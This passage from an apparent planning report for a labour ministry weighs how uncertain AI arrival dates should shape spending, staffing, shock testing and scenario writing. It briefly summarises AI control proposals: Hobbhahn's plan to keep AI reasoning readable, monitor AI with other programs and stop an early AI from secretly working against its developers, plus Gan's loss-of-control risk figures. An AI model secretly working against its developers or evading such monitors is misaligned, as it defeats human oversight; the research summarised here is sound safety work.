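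Cook and Corlouer also tested a late warning, or "fire alarm", after which the funder knows that AGI is close. With six months' warning and a tenth of the money still spendable, the measure of success was 36% higher than with no warning. With a year's warning and a fifth of the money still spendable, it was 56% higher. In their runs, the prospect of a warning made it best to spend faster beforehand. In a later update, Cook expected the opposite effect, so it's unclear from the model whether a possible warning should make funders spend more slowly.

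The model has about 40 inputs, and Cook spent only five minutes thinking about some of them. The authors expected its biggest weakness to be that it leaves out safety research that other people pay for. Money that a funder saves for a late arrival can also disappear before then. More than half of the $32.3 billion behind the model's starting sum was the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company FTX went bankrupt less than three weeks after publication.

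The November update gave nearly every input a range of values and let the fund shrink as well as grow. The best constant spending rate was then 4–6% a year. This is far below 35%, but Cook and Corlouer estimated that AI safety funders were spending at most 3%. Their advice to spend somewhat faster is therefore more robust than any single figure in the table.

#### What a better forecast is worth

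*How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022) uses the model to estimate how much a funder gains by correcting a wrong forecast. It compares a forecast with a median of 2027 to the Metaculus forecast at the time, whose median was 2039. According to the summary, a funder who moved from near certainty in the later forecast to the earlier one, and changed its spending to match, would raise its measure of success by 40%. Moving the other way would raise it by 20%. However, the results section describes larger gains from correcting wrong confidence in an early date, so the work doesn't establish which mistake is worse.

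The more useful result for the ministry is that changing the weight on one forecast by less than ten percentage points made almost no difference to the outcome. The large losses came from big errors made with great confidence. A ministry that gives real weight to both early and late dates has therefore already avoided the worst losses, and it shouldn't spend months deciding whether early arrival has a 40% or a 45% chance.

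### The case for plans that work soon

One argument for short-horizon plans is that people who prepare for AI to arrive early will have years to change course if it arrives late, while people who prepare for a late arrival will have no time to adjust if it comes early. Delaney lists this as the option value of starting with the early case.

Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, made a concrete version of the case in January 2025 in *What's the short timeline plan?* (Hobbhahn, 2025). He imagines an AI company that expects to build AGI by 2027 and will accept a delay of at most three months, and asks what safety researchers could tell it to do. He thinks the question needs an answer if there is more than a 10% chance that AI will be able to replace a company's top researchers by 2027. The AI Futures Project's November forecasts put the chance well above 10%.

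Hobbhahn starts with two minimum requirements. The model must be secure against theft, and the first AI that greatly speeds up safety research must not succeed in secretly working against its developers. He then assumes that researchers make no major breakthroughs, that governments sign no major treaties and that companies build AI much as they do now. He therefore proposes improvements to existing methods. For example, companies should keep the AI's written reasoning readable, use other programs to monitor the AI, and limit the damage it could do if it were hostile.

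He calls the post low-effort and says the plan has almost no theoretical grounding. A commenter on *What's the short timeline plan?* adds that because the plan assumes governments won't react in time, it leaves out work that could make them more likely to act, or to act well. That is a drawback of planning for the worst case, but the assumptions also make the plan useful, because it doesn't depend on anything that might take ten years.

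Google DeepMind has made a similar choice. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) says it is highly uncertain when powerful AI will arrive, but plausible that it will be by 2030. The paper therefore proposes an "anytime" approach, made up of measures that developers can put in place quickly whenever they need them. It concentrates on measures that fit into current AI development and leaves out more fundamental research that could take many years, even though that research might make AI safer in the end.

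The ministry could apply the same test. It could pay emergency support through the existing benefits system within weeks. A purpose-built system might work better but take five years to build, and the ministry needs to be able to use the existing one until then.

Measures that fit today's methods may not fit later ones, though. Shah and colleagues assume that developers will keep building AI in broadly the current way, and they accept that many of their plans would no longer be appropriate if a different approach took over. The longer transformative AI takes to arrive, the more likely such a change becomes. Short-horizon plans therefore protect best against an early arrival, and planners can't count on them for a late one.

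### The case for slow, compounding work

In the Forethought essay, Ord urges governments, universities and civil society to do more to prepare for early arrival. But he thinks people who already work on AI's risks may be doing too much of this, and may have gone from hedging against an early date to betting on one. He isn't sure, because nobody has a full picture of what those people are working on.

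Ord worries most about losing projects that start slowly and grow. When he met Allan Dafoe ten years ago, Dafoe was trying to found a field called AI governance, and Ord didn't know what the term meant. The field now has hundreds of practitioners, and governments compete for their advice. If everyone in 2016 had accepted only projects that would produce results within two years, that work would have looked like a poor choice.

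People preparing for late arrival also need different plans, because the world will have changed by then. Ord advises them to depend less on today's politicians and companies, and to spend less time following AI news.

Ord's view in 2026 looks like the reverse of Cotton-Barratt's in 2015, but the same formula can produce both. Cotton-Barratt thought too few people were preparing for an early arrival. If many have since started, *x* has risen in the early case and the value of adding one more person has fallen. Which view is right today depends partly on how much effort each period now gets. Delaney suggests measuring this, but nobody seems to have done so.

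A slow project might also be useful if AI arrives before it is finished. Vladimir Nesov argues in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* that researchers could hand incomplete work to the first capable AI systems, which might otherwise have to rely more on their own judgment about what to study. The benefit is uncertain, and the hours spent on the project could have gone to something that was ready in time. Nesov's argument is more convincing for research than for the ministry's qualification, because an AI can continue a half-written theory but half a degree doesn't help a student find work.

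### Why individuals can specialise

In a July 2026 interview summarised in Wiblin's *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord agrees that work aimed at early arrival has special advantages, because it is more concrete, fewer people do it, and it prepares for the time when society is least ready. But he rejects the advice that everyone should work only on projects that produce results within a year or two. He would rather have people specialise, so that the community as a whole prepares for every possible arrival date.

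Specialising gets more work done because people are good at different things. Suppose one team can produce 10 units of useful work for an early arrival or 4 for a late one, and another team can produce 4 or 10. If both split their time equally, together they produce 7 units for each case, compared with 10 if each team does what it is best at. The teams can specialise this way without changing their views of when AI will arrive.

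Delaney makes the same point about careers. Someone who already works at a leading AI company or in an important government post should usually plan for very early arrival. A secondary-school student should plan for later arrival, even if they agree on how likely each date is. Work on a company's internal policies could matter within months, while efforts to influence policy in China or in middle-sized countries are more useful if AI takes longer.

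The arrangement fails if everyone makes the same choice independently. In the example with 10 units of effort in the early case and 90 in the late case, suppose ten organisations each control 5 of the 90. Each can see that an extra unit is worth more in the early case. If two switch, the division becomes the ideal 20 and 80. If all ten switch, it becomes 60 and 40, and an extra unit is then worth six times as much in the late case. Each organisation followed the rule correctly, but none allowed for what the others would do. As Wiblin summarises Ord's view, the mistake is to act as though one date were certain and let everyone else make the same bet.

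The ministry has an advantage here because it controls its own departments. It can ask the unemployment office to prepare for 2028 while its pension lawyers draft a law for 2040, and then check that their combined effort roughly matches the probabilities it assigns to different arrival dates. It has less control over unions, universities and other ministries, so it should ask what they plan to do before assuming they will cover the dates it leaves out.

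People who prepare for an early arrival also need protection. Cotton-Barratt points out that if AI doesn't come soon, their work will probably look like a waste of time, and that fear of looking foolish keeps people away from it. A manager who judged the unemployment office in 2029 by whether AI had arrived would teach the staff never to prepare for an unlikely date again. It would be fairer to judge whether the preparation was worth doing given what the ministry knew in 2026.

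## How near-term shocks change the arrival date and the plan

The ministry will probably have to deal with another emergency before transformative AI arrives. A war, market crash or pandemic could delay AI and give the ministry more time to prepare, but it could also take away the money and staff the ministry needs to use that time.

### What a shock can change

Some shocks move the arrival date. Conflict over Taiwan is a clear case because the island is the West's biggest source of chips. In the Forethought essay, Ord mentions a Chinese invasion as something that may have happened by 2035, though he gives no probability for it. Losing Taiwan's chips would slow AI companies down. But a government at war might also spend heavily on military AI, so the ministry can't be sure whether a conflict would delay transformative AI or bring it sooner.

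Other shocks damage the planner. In a pandemic, the ministry's staff would fall ill or be busy paying emergency benefits, and its reserves would lose value. Norges Bank Investment Management's *Stress testing* estimates that a repeat of the market movements of February and March 2020 would cost Norway's sovereign wealth fund 13.3% of its value.

A shock can also change what is politically possible. Mass layoffs might win support for a tax on company profits that parliament had always rejected, or a recession might turn voters against any new tax.

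If AI investment fell, companies would build fewer data centres, pension reserves that hold technology shares would shrink, and governments might lose interest in preparing for AI even though they would have more time to do it.

### How Norway's fund tests for shocks

Norway's sovereign wealth fund has to plan over decades and survive shocks along the way. It holds about 21 trillion kroner ($2.2 trillion), according to *NBIM quantifies the portfolio threat of economic fragmentation*. Bicer (2026) reports in *Norway's $2T sovereign wealth fund could 'disappear' amid global crisis* that it also pays for about a quarter of Norway's public spending.

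The fund's managers use two kinds of test. In a historical test, they apply the market movements of a past crisis to the fund's current holdings. In a hypothetical test, they describe a crisis that hasn't happened and translate it into changes in dividends, inflation, interest rates and the extra return that investors demand for taking risks. They then calculate what those changes would do to the fund. The latest hypothetical tests use its holdings at the end of 2025:

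| Scenario | Shares | Bonds | Whole fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI correction: AI spending fails to raise productivity as expected | −53% | +10% | −35% |
| Fragmented world: rival economic blocs, tariffs and limits on foreign investment | −49% | −5% | −37% |
| Regional debt crisis | −39% | −15% | −32% |
| Extreme weather and crop failures | −24% | −10% | −20% |

Bonds soften the loss only in the AI correction, because Norges Bank Investment Management assumes central banks would cut interest rates in response. In the other three scenarios, shares, bonds and property all fall together. The fund manager also warns that several scenarios could happen at once and cause a larger loss than any one of them. For example, a trade war could ruin the return on AI investment.

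The estimated loss from an AI correction was 18% a year earlier, according to Norges Bank's *Geopolitical risk and concentration risk in the equity index* (2026). The estimate has since almost doubled because AI companies became a larger part of the market and the managers made the scenario more severe. A ministry that tested its reserve against an AI crash in 2024 and did not repeat the test would now be relying on a figure that is far too low.

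The managers can test for a crash without predicting one. Realtid's *Oljefonden på hal is* reports that the fund's chief executive, Nicolai Tangen, has no strong view on whether AI shares are in a bubble. However, his own worst case is much worse than the published test. In August 2026, he said that a depression caused by a burst AI bubble and a trade war could wipe out at least 80% of the value of shares. About 70% of the fund is in shares, so an 80% fall would cut its value by about 56% even if nothing else fell.

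The published tests don't include probabilities, but Norges Bank's analysts internally assign a probability to each course a geopolitical crisis could take and revise it every quarter, based partly on market data. They also choose indicators to watch and rehearse crises with the Ministry of Finance. Even so, the bank expects that the fund will often have lost money before anyone can act, and that it is too big to sell its holdings quickly. The bank therefore follows a rule that keeps about 70% of the fund in shares, which makes it buy shares after a large fall in their price rather than try to sell in time.

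The fund faced a milder version of the test in 2026. Money.pl's *Wyparowało 160 mld dol. Norweski fundusz stracił 8 proc. wartości* (2026) reports that by early November it had lost 8% of its value, or more than $160 billion, in just over four months, mainly on American companies. That is less than a quarter of the loss in the AI correction.

The four published scenarios omit one that the labour ministry needs to test, in which AI succeeds so well that wages collapse. If the ministry's pension reserve held AI shares, the reserve might gain in that case while contributions fell. In a crash, the reserve might lose value while contributions held up better. The ministry should test its reserve and contributions together, against both AI failure and AI success.

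### Whether a shock or the breakthrough comes first

Suppose shocks occur at a rate *s* a year, the breakthrough has a hazard rate *h*, and neither affects the other. The chance that a shock comes first is

s / (s + h)

If shocks come at 10% a year in the two-rate example, the chance that one comes before AI is 33% when AI's arrival rate is the fast 20% a year and 83% when it is the slow 2%. The average of the two chances is 58%.

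The Norwegian fund's historical tests offer a rough check on the 10%. They cover 15 well-known market events between May 1997 and the end of 2025. Counting those that would have cost the fund a given share of its value gives the following rates:

| Loss to the fund | Events since 1997 | Rate a year | Chance that one comes before AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 10% | 5 | 17% | 68% |
| At least 15% | 2 | 7% | 52% |
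| At least 25% | 1 | 3.5% | 39% |

So 10% a year is reasonable for a shock that is serious but not extreme. But the count is no help in judging the worst cases, because three of the four hypothetical scenarios are more severe than anything on the historical list, including the financial crisis of 2008. The list also covers only financial losses, and a pandemic that costs the fund 13% can do much more harm to a labour ministry.

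A shock helps the ministry finish a project before transformative AI arrives only if it delays AI more than it delays the project. Suppose the ministry has just started a ten-year project when a shock halts AI progress for three years. That leaves only seven years of AI progress before the project is finished, so the chance of finishing in time rises from 48% to 56%. If the shock also delays the project by three years, the chance stays at 48%.

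The harm from a budget cut can easily outweigh the benefit of a delay to AI. If the ministry loses 35% of its money and the work slows in proportion, the ten-year project takes 15.4 years. Even if AI is halted for three of those years, the chance of finishing in time is only 43%, which is lower than it would have been with no shock and no delay to AI.

### When shocks depend on AI progress

Those calculations treat shocks as unrelated to AI, but some shocks happen because AI is improving quickly, and others because it has disappointed investors. Either kind changes the ministry's forecast as well as its timetable.

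Suppose a certain type of accident is three times as likely in a year when AI is on the fast path as when it is on the slow one. If one happens today, the odds on the fast rate rise from 1:1 to 3:1. A market crash caused by disappointing AI products might shift the odds by the same amount in the other direction. The ten-year project's chance of finishing in time would then be:

| What the shock suggests about AI | If AI progress continues | If AI progress halts for three years |
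|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48% | 56% |
| It is on the fast path | 31% | 40% |
| It is on the slow path | 65% | 71% |

An accident that stops AI development for three years can leave the ministry with less chance of finishing than it thought it had the day before, because the ministry also learns that AI was closer than it believed. After each shock, the ministry should ask what caused it before deciding how much time it has gained.

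Shocks of this sort also make it more likely that something goes wrong before the breakthrough. If they come at a rate of 30% a year on the fast path and 10% on the slow one, the chance that one comes before the breakthrough rises from 58% to 72%.

### How much the interruptions of 2026 delayed AI

#### Paused training

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its training for two weeks after a security incident. It restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August and began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days later. In September it paused training again, until 1 October. These pauses show that a shock can interrupt AI development, but they lasted only about three weeks in total. In the two-rate example, a three-week delay to AI raises a five-year project's chance of finishing in time by about a quarter of a percentage point.

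Even that probably overstates the effect, because OpenAI's competitors kept working. If one company would have reached transformative AI in 24 months and another in 26, a six-month pause at the first company would delay arrival by only two months.

A company can also make up some of the lost time. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a company whose computing power doubles every six months, whether or not it is training new models. The company needs 18 months at full speed to get from AI that automates software engineering to AI that beats top experts at almost everything. If it pauses for a year at the start, it has four times the computing power when it resumes, which doubles the speed of its research. Gan's equations imply that it finishes only about five months late.

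That recovery depends on the supply of chips and electricity, so a year without training has quite different effects from a year without new chips. After a blockade of Taiwan, a company would have no extra computing power to draw on.

In late September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Such a decision delays deployment but not necessarily capability, since the company still has the model. For the ministry, the delay might postpone the effects on office jobs without making the pension records any safer.

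#### Blocked data centres and falling shares

Texas paused approvals for data centres in 2026. Such a pause affects companies' computing power only once the data centres would have opened. UBS analysts estimated that construction pauses could put at risk about 30% of the capacity that the United States expects to add in 2028, according to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026).

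The likely delay to AI is smaller than that figure suggests. If capacity would have doubled in 2028, losing 30% of the addition means it grows by 70% instead. If growth then returns to its original pace, capacity reaches the doubled level about three months late. The loss matters much more if growth stays lower for years.

Investors were already nervous before the November elections. Bloomberg's *Nasdaq 100 Enters Correction as Megacap Results Amplify AI Fears* (2026) reported that on 2 November the Nasdaq 100, an index of large and mostly technology companies, was more than 10% below its October peak. On 5 November, an index of chip companies fell by as much as 11.2%. Oreskovic's *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* (2026) connects that fall with the vote on 3 November, when Americans overwhelmingly rejected data centres. The vote may have made things worse, but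 it can't explain the earlier losses.

By later that month, seven of the largest technology companies had lost more than $4 trillion in value in about six weeks, according to The Standard's *Has AI's honeymoon ended on Wall Street?* (2026). But falling share prices delay AI only if companies can no longer pay for chips and staff, and the evidence on that was mixed. The cost of insuring the debt of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, reached a record, yet Anthropic raised $91 billion when it went public that month. The ministry would learn more from what AI companies spend over the next two years than from a week of falling share prices.

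### What a longer wait adds

#### More change

If transformative AI arrives in 2028, Ord expects the world to look much as it does now, with the same American president, leading companies and main technologies. An arrival in 2035 would follow nine years of change. He points out that the past nine years included a pandemic, the invasion of Ukraine and the first large language models.

Some of this change is predictable and some is random. For example, American limits on chip exports give China a reason to build its own chip industry, and by 2035 it would have had 13 years to do it. Random shocks add to such trends. If they occur at a rate of 10% a year, the chance of at least one is 18% in two years and 59% in nine. In the two-rate example, the ministry should expect an average of 0.5 shocks before AI arrives if the fast rate is correct, and 5 if the slow rate is correct.

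A plan for late arrival therefore has to survive several emergencies that a plan for early arrival may never face. If the ministry's 2040 pension reform works only with today's coalition, reserve and trading partners, losing any of them could make it fail, even though AI is unlikely to arrive before the reform is finished.

#### Risk per year and risk per step

A longer wait also exposes people for longer to risks that recur every year, such as the risk of an asteroid strike. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) calls these state risks because they last as long as the world remains in a vulnerable state. A step risk comes from a particular event, such as switching on the first AI that far exceeds human abilities, and waiting longer does not add to it.

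Over a period of *T* years that includes *N* steps in capability, the two add up to a cumulative hazard of

H = uT + vN

where *u* is the risk per year and *v* the risk per step. The chance of a catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). If developers take twice as long over the same steps, *T* doubles and *N* stays the same. Slowing down therefore makes people safer only if they use the time to reduce *u* or *v*.

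*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) models a one-year pause in all science and makes a similar point. In the version that includes extinction, the pause delays the dangerous period by a year, but humanity still has to get through it.

How long a delay remains useful depends on both the risk from AI and the risk of other catastrophes in the meantime. Suppose, as an invented example, that other catastrophes have a 0.5% chance of happening each year, that AI's arrival carries a one-off risk of 10%, and that each year of safety research removes a tenth of the remaining AI risk. The first year of delay then removes one percentage point of AI risk and adds half a point of risk from other catastrophes. The reduction in AI risk shrinks each year, and from the eighth year on, each year of delay adds more risk than it removes.

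In their Forethought note, Taylor and MacAskill suggest that the yearly risk could be unusually high just before very powerful AI arrives. Early systems could make it easier to engineer a pandemic before better ones help prevent it, and great powers may be more likely to fight while each fears that the other will build very powerful AI first. So even someone who would welcome a long wait before AI becomes dangerous has a reason to want very powerful AI to arrive soon after that.

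In Gan's scenario, a pause that begins when the most capable model is already running is much more dangerous than one that begins early. The scenario uses the AI Futures Project's judgment that 18 months of development at full speed carries a 75% chance of people losing control of AI, and it divides the danger equally between operating a model and moving to a stronger one. The danger of just operating the current model rises from about 0.002 a month at the start to about 0.6 a month by the end, roughly 250 times as high.

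In the same scenario, a twelve-month pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. Gan set the productivity of safety research to produce the 40%, which was also the AI Futures Project's judgment, so the result isn't evidence that pauses work. Nobody has measured how much risk a month of safety research removes. Gan also notes that other forecasters put the chance of catastrophe far below 75%, with median answers of 5–10% in surveys of AI researchers.

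The same distinction helps the labour ministry. Recessions and pandemics are risks per year, so a later arrival leaves time for more of them. Attacks on the pension records are partly a risk per step, because each more capable generation of AI may find weaknesses that the last one missed. If AI progress slows, the ministry will face the same number of new generations but have longer to repair its systems between them.

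### Whether urgent work crowds out long-range work

A shock can do the most damage to a long-range project by giving the ministry a reason to cancel it. Suppose that shocks come at a rate of 10% a year and that each one diverts the team designing the seven-year qualification to emergency work for a year. The project then takes 7.7 years on average, and in the two-rate example its chance of finishing before AI falls from 56% to about 54%, so lending staff to an emergency does little harm if they come back. If the ministry instead cancels the project at the first shock, the chance falls to 28%, because the project has only an even chance of going seven years without one.

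Some people have the opposite worry, that talk of existential risk from AI draws attention away from present harms such as biased algorithms and lost jobs. *Attention on existential risk from AI* describes this dispute and reports that others think both concerns can coexist.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this on 10,800 people in three online experiments between February and June 2024. Two experiments used only American participants, and the third used half British and half American participants. One group read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about its immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they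 would differ in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter.

The headlines about existential risk made people more worried about it. On a five-point scale, they raised participants' ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. But every group still thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

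In the second experiment, however, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the number of tests, this narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. The third experiment was larger and found a small difference in the opposite direction, which could easily be chance. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that there is no consistent evidence of distraction, which is a fair reading of mixed results. In a University of Zurich news release, Hoes said that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

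The experiment can't show what happens to budgets, because a participant can rate both dangers highly, while money a ministry spends on one isn't available for the other. The participants were also members of the public who had just read a few headlines, not officials who had spent years under pressure from a minister. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts the finding as evidence about individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

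These results also don't show whether urgent events displace long-range work, which is the ministry's main concern. The ministry may have better evidence in its own files. It can look up how many people were working on projects of five years or more before the last recession, how many of them it moved to emergency work, and how many of those had returned two years later.

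## Building scenarios when the date is unknown

The ministry can now calculate the chance that a course finishes before transformative AI arrives, or that a recession comes first. But those figures don't show how its strategy would cope with a bad decade, in which payroll contributions start to fall for a new reason when the reserve is already spent and half the staff are paying out emergency benefits. To find out, planners write scenarios, which describe possible sequences of events, and test the plan against them.

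### Scenario planning at Shell

The French government, RAND and the American military were using scenarios in the 1950s. The oil company Royal Dutch/Shell adopted the method in the early 1970s and made it famous. Pierre Wack led much of that work, and his *Scenarios* (Wack, 1985) describes what went wrong as well as what worked.

Shell had been planning with a system that looked six years ahead and assumed more of the same. Wack argues that forecasts are dangerous because they are often right. Managers learn to trust them, and then the forecasts fail when the whole business environment shifts.

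His first attempt, at Shell's French company, produced four scenarios by varying whether France opened up its oil market and whether natural gas was plentiful or scarce. Each scenario had an obvious strategy that conflicted with the others, so managers couldn't use them to decide anything. A later set of four for the whole company was consistent and full of numbers, but top management couldn't act on that one either.

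The planners made progress when they separated outcomes that were still uncertain from those that earlier events had already settled. In Wack's example, anyone who knows that heavy rain has fallen on the upper Ganges can predict a flood at Rishikesh within two days and at Benares about a week later. The labour ministry can likewise predict ageing from events that have already happened.

Shell's planners then studied what each oil-producing country wanted. Saudi Arabia had enormous reserves but could not usefully spend the income from pumping as fast as its customers wished. Indonesia needed the money but lacked the oil. Wack's team found no country with both ample reserves and a strong reason to pump them quickly, and concluded that a disruption was coming, though they remained uncertain about its date, size and the reactions to it.

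In September 1972, the team presented two groups of scenarios. In one, the disruption came in 1975, when producers were due to renegotiate prices. In the other, there was enough oil to avoid it. The second group was mainly meant to show managers what they would have to believe in order to carry on as before. One of its scenarios required three very unlikely conditions at once: huge discoveries in every region, producers willing to use up their main asset, and no war, accident or surge in demand after spare capacity had gone.

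The oil crisis came in autumn 1973, two years earlier than in the scenarios. Shell had thought through the event without knowing its date, which is what the ministry needs to do for AI. But this account comes from Wack, who ran the programme, and no one can know how Shell would have fared without it. He also reports that no more than a third of Shell's main decision centres were acting on the scenarios after the 1972 presentations.

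A forecaster estimates how likely an event is, while a scenario planner describes how events might fit together so that people can rehearse their response. Harvard Business Review (2013) stresses that Shell's scenario planning was never really about prediction. Herman Kahn, a futurist whose work Shell's planners had noticed, called the result "ersatz experience", according to Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020). Scenarios are most useful for events with no clear precedent. A scenario that never happens may still be worth writing if it exposes a weakness in the plan.

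### Using the date as an axis

By 1973, Wack's team regarded the disruption as certain, but many managers didn't want to stop expanding refineries and tanker fleets. The planners therefore added two "phantom" scenarios, in which the disruption came five or fifteen years late. They based the delays on how long Shell typically needed to bring a new facility into service (five years) and to pay it off (fifteen), not on a forecast. The phantoms showed how much the company would regret preparing for a disruption that had still not come.

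The ministry can choose its periods in the same way. If AI arrives within five years, the seven-year qualification will not have produced any graduates. If it arrives in five to twenty years, it will probably interrupt a working programme. If it arrives later, the twenty-year strategy will already have ended. In the two-rate example, the chances of AI arriving in these periods are about 36%, 29% and 34%.

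Each period needs two versions, one with an earlier shock and one without. If shocks come at a rate of 10% a year and have no connection with AI, the chance that AI arrives between years *a* and *b* with no shock before it is

∫ₐᵇ f(t) × e^(−0.1t) dt

where f(t) describes how likely arrival is around year *t*, and e^(−0.1t) is the chance that no shock has happened by then. For arrivals after year 20, the grid below counts only shocks during the strategy itself.

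Suppose the ministry tests two policies on the grid. The qualification takes seven years to produce its first class and then yields 1,000 graduates a year. A larger retraining service takes one year to set up and then trains 400 people a year. AI arrives at the end of year 3, at the end of year 12 or after the strategy ends. The shock comes in year 2, when it diverts the course team for a year and doubles the number of people who retrain.

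| Arrival | Earlier shock? | Chance | Graduates from the qualification | People retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 5 years | No | 30% | 0 | 800 |
| Within 5 years | Yes | 7% | 0 | 1,200 |
| In 5 to 20 years | No | 11% | 6,000 | 4,400 |
| In 5 to 20 years | Yes | 18% | 5,000, or 0 if cancelled | 4,800 |
| Later | No | 5% | 14,000 | 7,600 |
| Later | Yes | 30% | 13,000, or 0 if cancelled | 8,000 |

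(The chances add up to 101% because of rounding.)

The qualification produces nothing if AI arrives early, however well the ministry runs it. In the other cases, the course loses 1,000 graduates to a shock if the team comes back after a year, and all of them if the ministry cancels it. Nobody can control whether the recession comes, but the ministry can decide today that staff it lends to an emergency will return.

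The least likely case, at 5%, is that transformative AI arrives late and no shock comes before it. A strategy that leaves out both AI and recessions is in effect a plan for that case. Scenarios in which AI arrives late should therefore nearly always include a shock.

The grid also has a weakness: it counts people without showing how much each one benefits. Somebody who retrains in year 2 for office work that AI takes over in year 3 gains very little, so the ministry has to ask what the people in the last column would do next. Choosing between the two policies once it knows the results is a separate question.

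### Following the order of events

When a scenario grid includes dates, people can end up arguing about them. Planners can avoid this by writing scenarios around the order of events and leaving the dates open. Because nobody knew when the oil shock would come, Wack's team at Shell simulated it before, during and after the next economic downturn. The simulations led Shell to prepare for a much deeper slump than it would otherwise have expected.

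Suppose the ministry has just started a ten-year pension reform. Under the same assumptions as the grid, events could unfold in three ways:

- The reform is finished before AI arrives (48%). The ministry has new ways to fund pensions when it needs them.
- AI arrives during the reform, with no recession before it (37%). The law is out of date, but the reserve is intact.
- A recession comes first, then AI, with the reform still unfinished (15%). The law is out of date and the reserve is depleted.

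The third case is easy to miss in the dated grid because it is spread over two periods. It needs much the same rehearsal whether it happens in 2029 or 2034, since in either year somebody has to decide which pensions to pay from a shrinking fund. Leaving out the date also keeps the story usable for longer, because one that opens with "In 2029" will look outdated in 2030 even if nothing important about it has changed.

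Even when a scenario gives no dates, it should give the length of the gaps between events, because a fund that has had ten years to recover from a recession is in a very different state from one that has had two. The number of possible orders also grows quickly, from 6 with three events to 120 with five, but the ministry only needs the ones that would change what somebody does.

In some scenarios, the date results from a decision made in the story. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the United States and China act together to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, from 2030 to 2040. The project calls this a recommendation and claims only that it is plausible enough to aim for, so the ministry can't count on the extra ten years. Because the scenario spells out its steps, readers can object to specific ones. One commented under the project's post that the story assumes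 political leaders will have adopted the AI safety community's view of the problem by 2028, and that it never considers the American government taking over the AI companies.

### How published AI scenarios handle the date

The economist Anton Korinek used AGI's arrival date to distinguish scenarios in the December 2023 issue of *Finance & Development*, the International Monetary Fund's magazine. In his first scenario, AI raises productivity and workers move into new jobs, as they did after earlier inventions. In the second, AGI arrives within twenty years, and in the third within five. The last two differ mainly in speed, so comparing them makes it easy to see how speed alone affects wages. Part of the period the scenarios cover has already passed, and the five-year one ends in 2028.

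The UK Government Office for Science built its 2023 and 2024 scenarios by combining several uncertainties, including how capable AI becomes, who controls it, how safe it is and how well countries get along. There are five scenarios for 2030, and in one of them AI disappoints. The OECD's more recent scenarios also stop at 2030, but they vary the speed of AI progress, which stalls, slows, continues or accelerates.

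A fixed end year makes scenarios easier to compare and keeps them close to today's evidence, but scenarios that end in 2030 can't include a breakthrough in 2038. The ministry could use the British and OECD scenarios for the "within 5 years" rows of its grid, but would have to write scenarios for the other rows itself.

Staff at the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, drafted its scenarios and then revised them in structured sessions with independent experts. CFG also took informal advice from other scenario projects, including AI 2027. A ministry that finds the same event in both CFG's scenarios and AI 2027 should therefore hesitate to count it as two independent opinions.

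CFG's *Advanced AI Possible Futures* concludes that there is no business-as-usual scenario, because even wide adoption of today's AI can change work and culture. That is believable, but planners still need a late case, because office work could change a great deal over twenty years while most adults continue to earn wages and pay into a pension fund.

### AI 2027 and its grades

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells one detailed story rather than sketching several. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that the group didn't think there were good scenarios that followed events all the way through.

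AI 2027 builds its scenario one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025 and continuing to an ending. Its authors threw away their first complete draft and repeated the process. They drew on trends, about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. After finishing the first ending, in which companies race ahead, they wrote a more hopeful one that starts from roughly the same premises but includes a slowdown.

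The two endings cover different responses to AI but not different arrival dates. The authors chose 2027 because it was their single most likely year, which is not the same as the date by which they thought arrival had a 50% chance. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for AGI at publication was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. They considered moving the story back by a year, but decided that this would take a lot of work and hardly change its implications. (Many readers took the year in the title for a firm prediction, which caused trouble of its own.)

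The authors have since used the story as a measuring stick. They compare events with the text, estimate how fast reality is moving relative to it, and stretch the remaining dates to match. If the scenario puts an event *n* months after its start and reality moves at a fraction *v* of the scenario's pace, the event is due after

n / v months

The story's most dramatic year, 2027, begins 21 months after publication and ends after 33. At the 65% pace that Lifland and Kokotajlo found for 2025, those become 32 and 51 months, or late 2027 and mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, they got mid-2028 to mid-2030. Some of the individual predictions came out as follows:

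| In the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|
| AI scores 85% on a standard coding test by mid-2025 | The best score was 74.5% |
| The leading company's yearly revenue reaches $18 billion | OpenAI reached about $20 billion |
| The leading company is worth $500 billion by June 2025 | OpenAI was, by October |
| The leading company is 3–9 months ahead of its rivals | The top American companies were within about two months of each other |
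| By mid-2026, China has merged its AI projects | No sign of it by August 2026 |

The overall grade depends on which predictions are counted and how they are weighted. Averaging by category gave 58–66% for 2025, but weighting every prediction equally gave a mean of 75%, because seven of the fifteen were about computing power. By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues put the pace at 70–90%, but they had dropped some old predictions from the calculation, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, where progress had been slow. Part of the improvement may therefore come from dropping those predictions.

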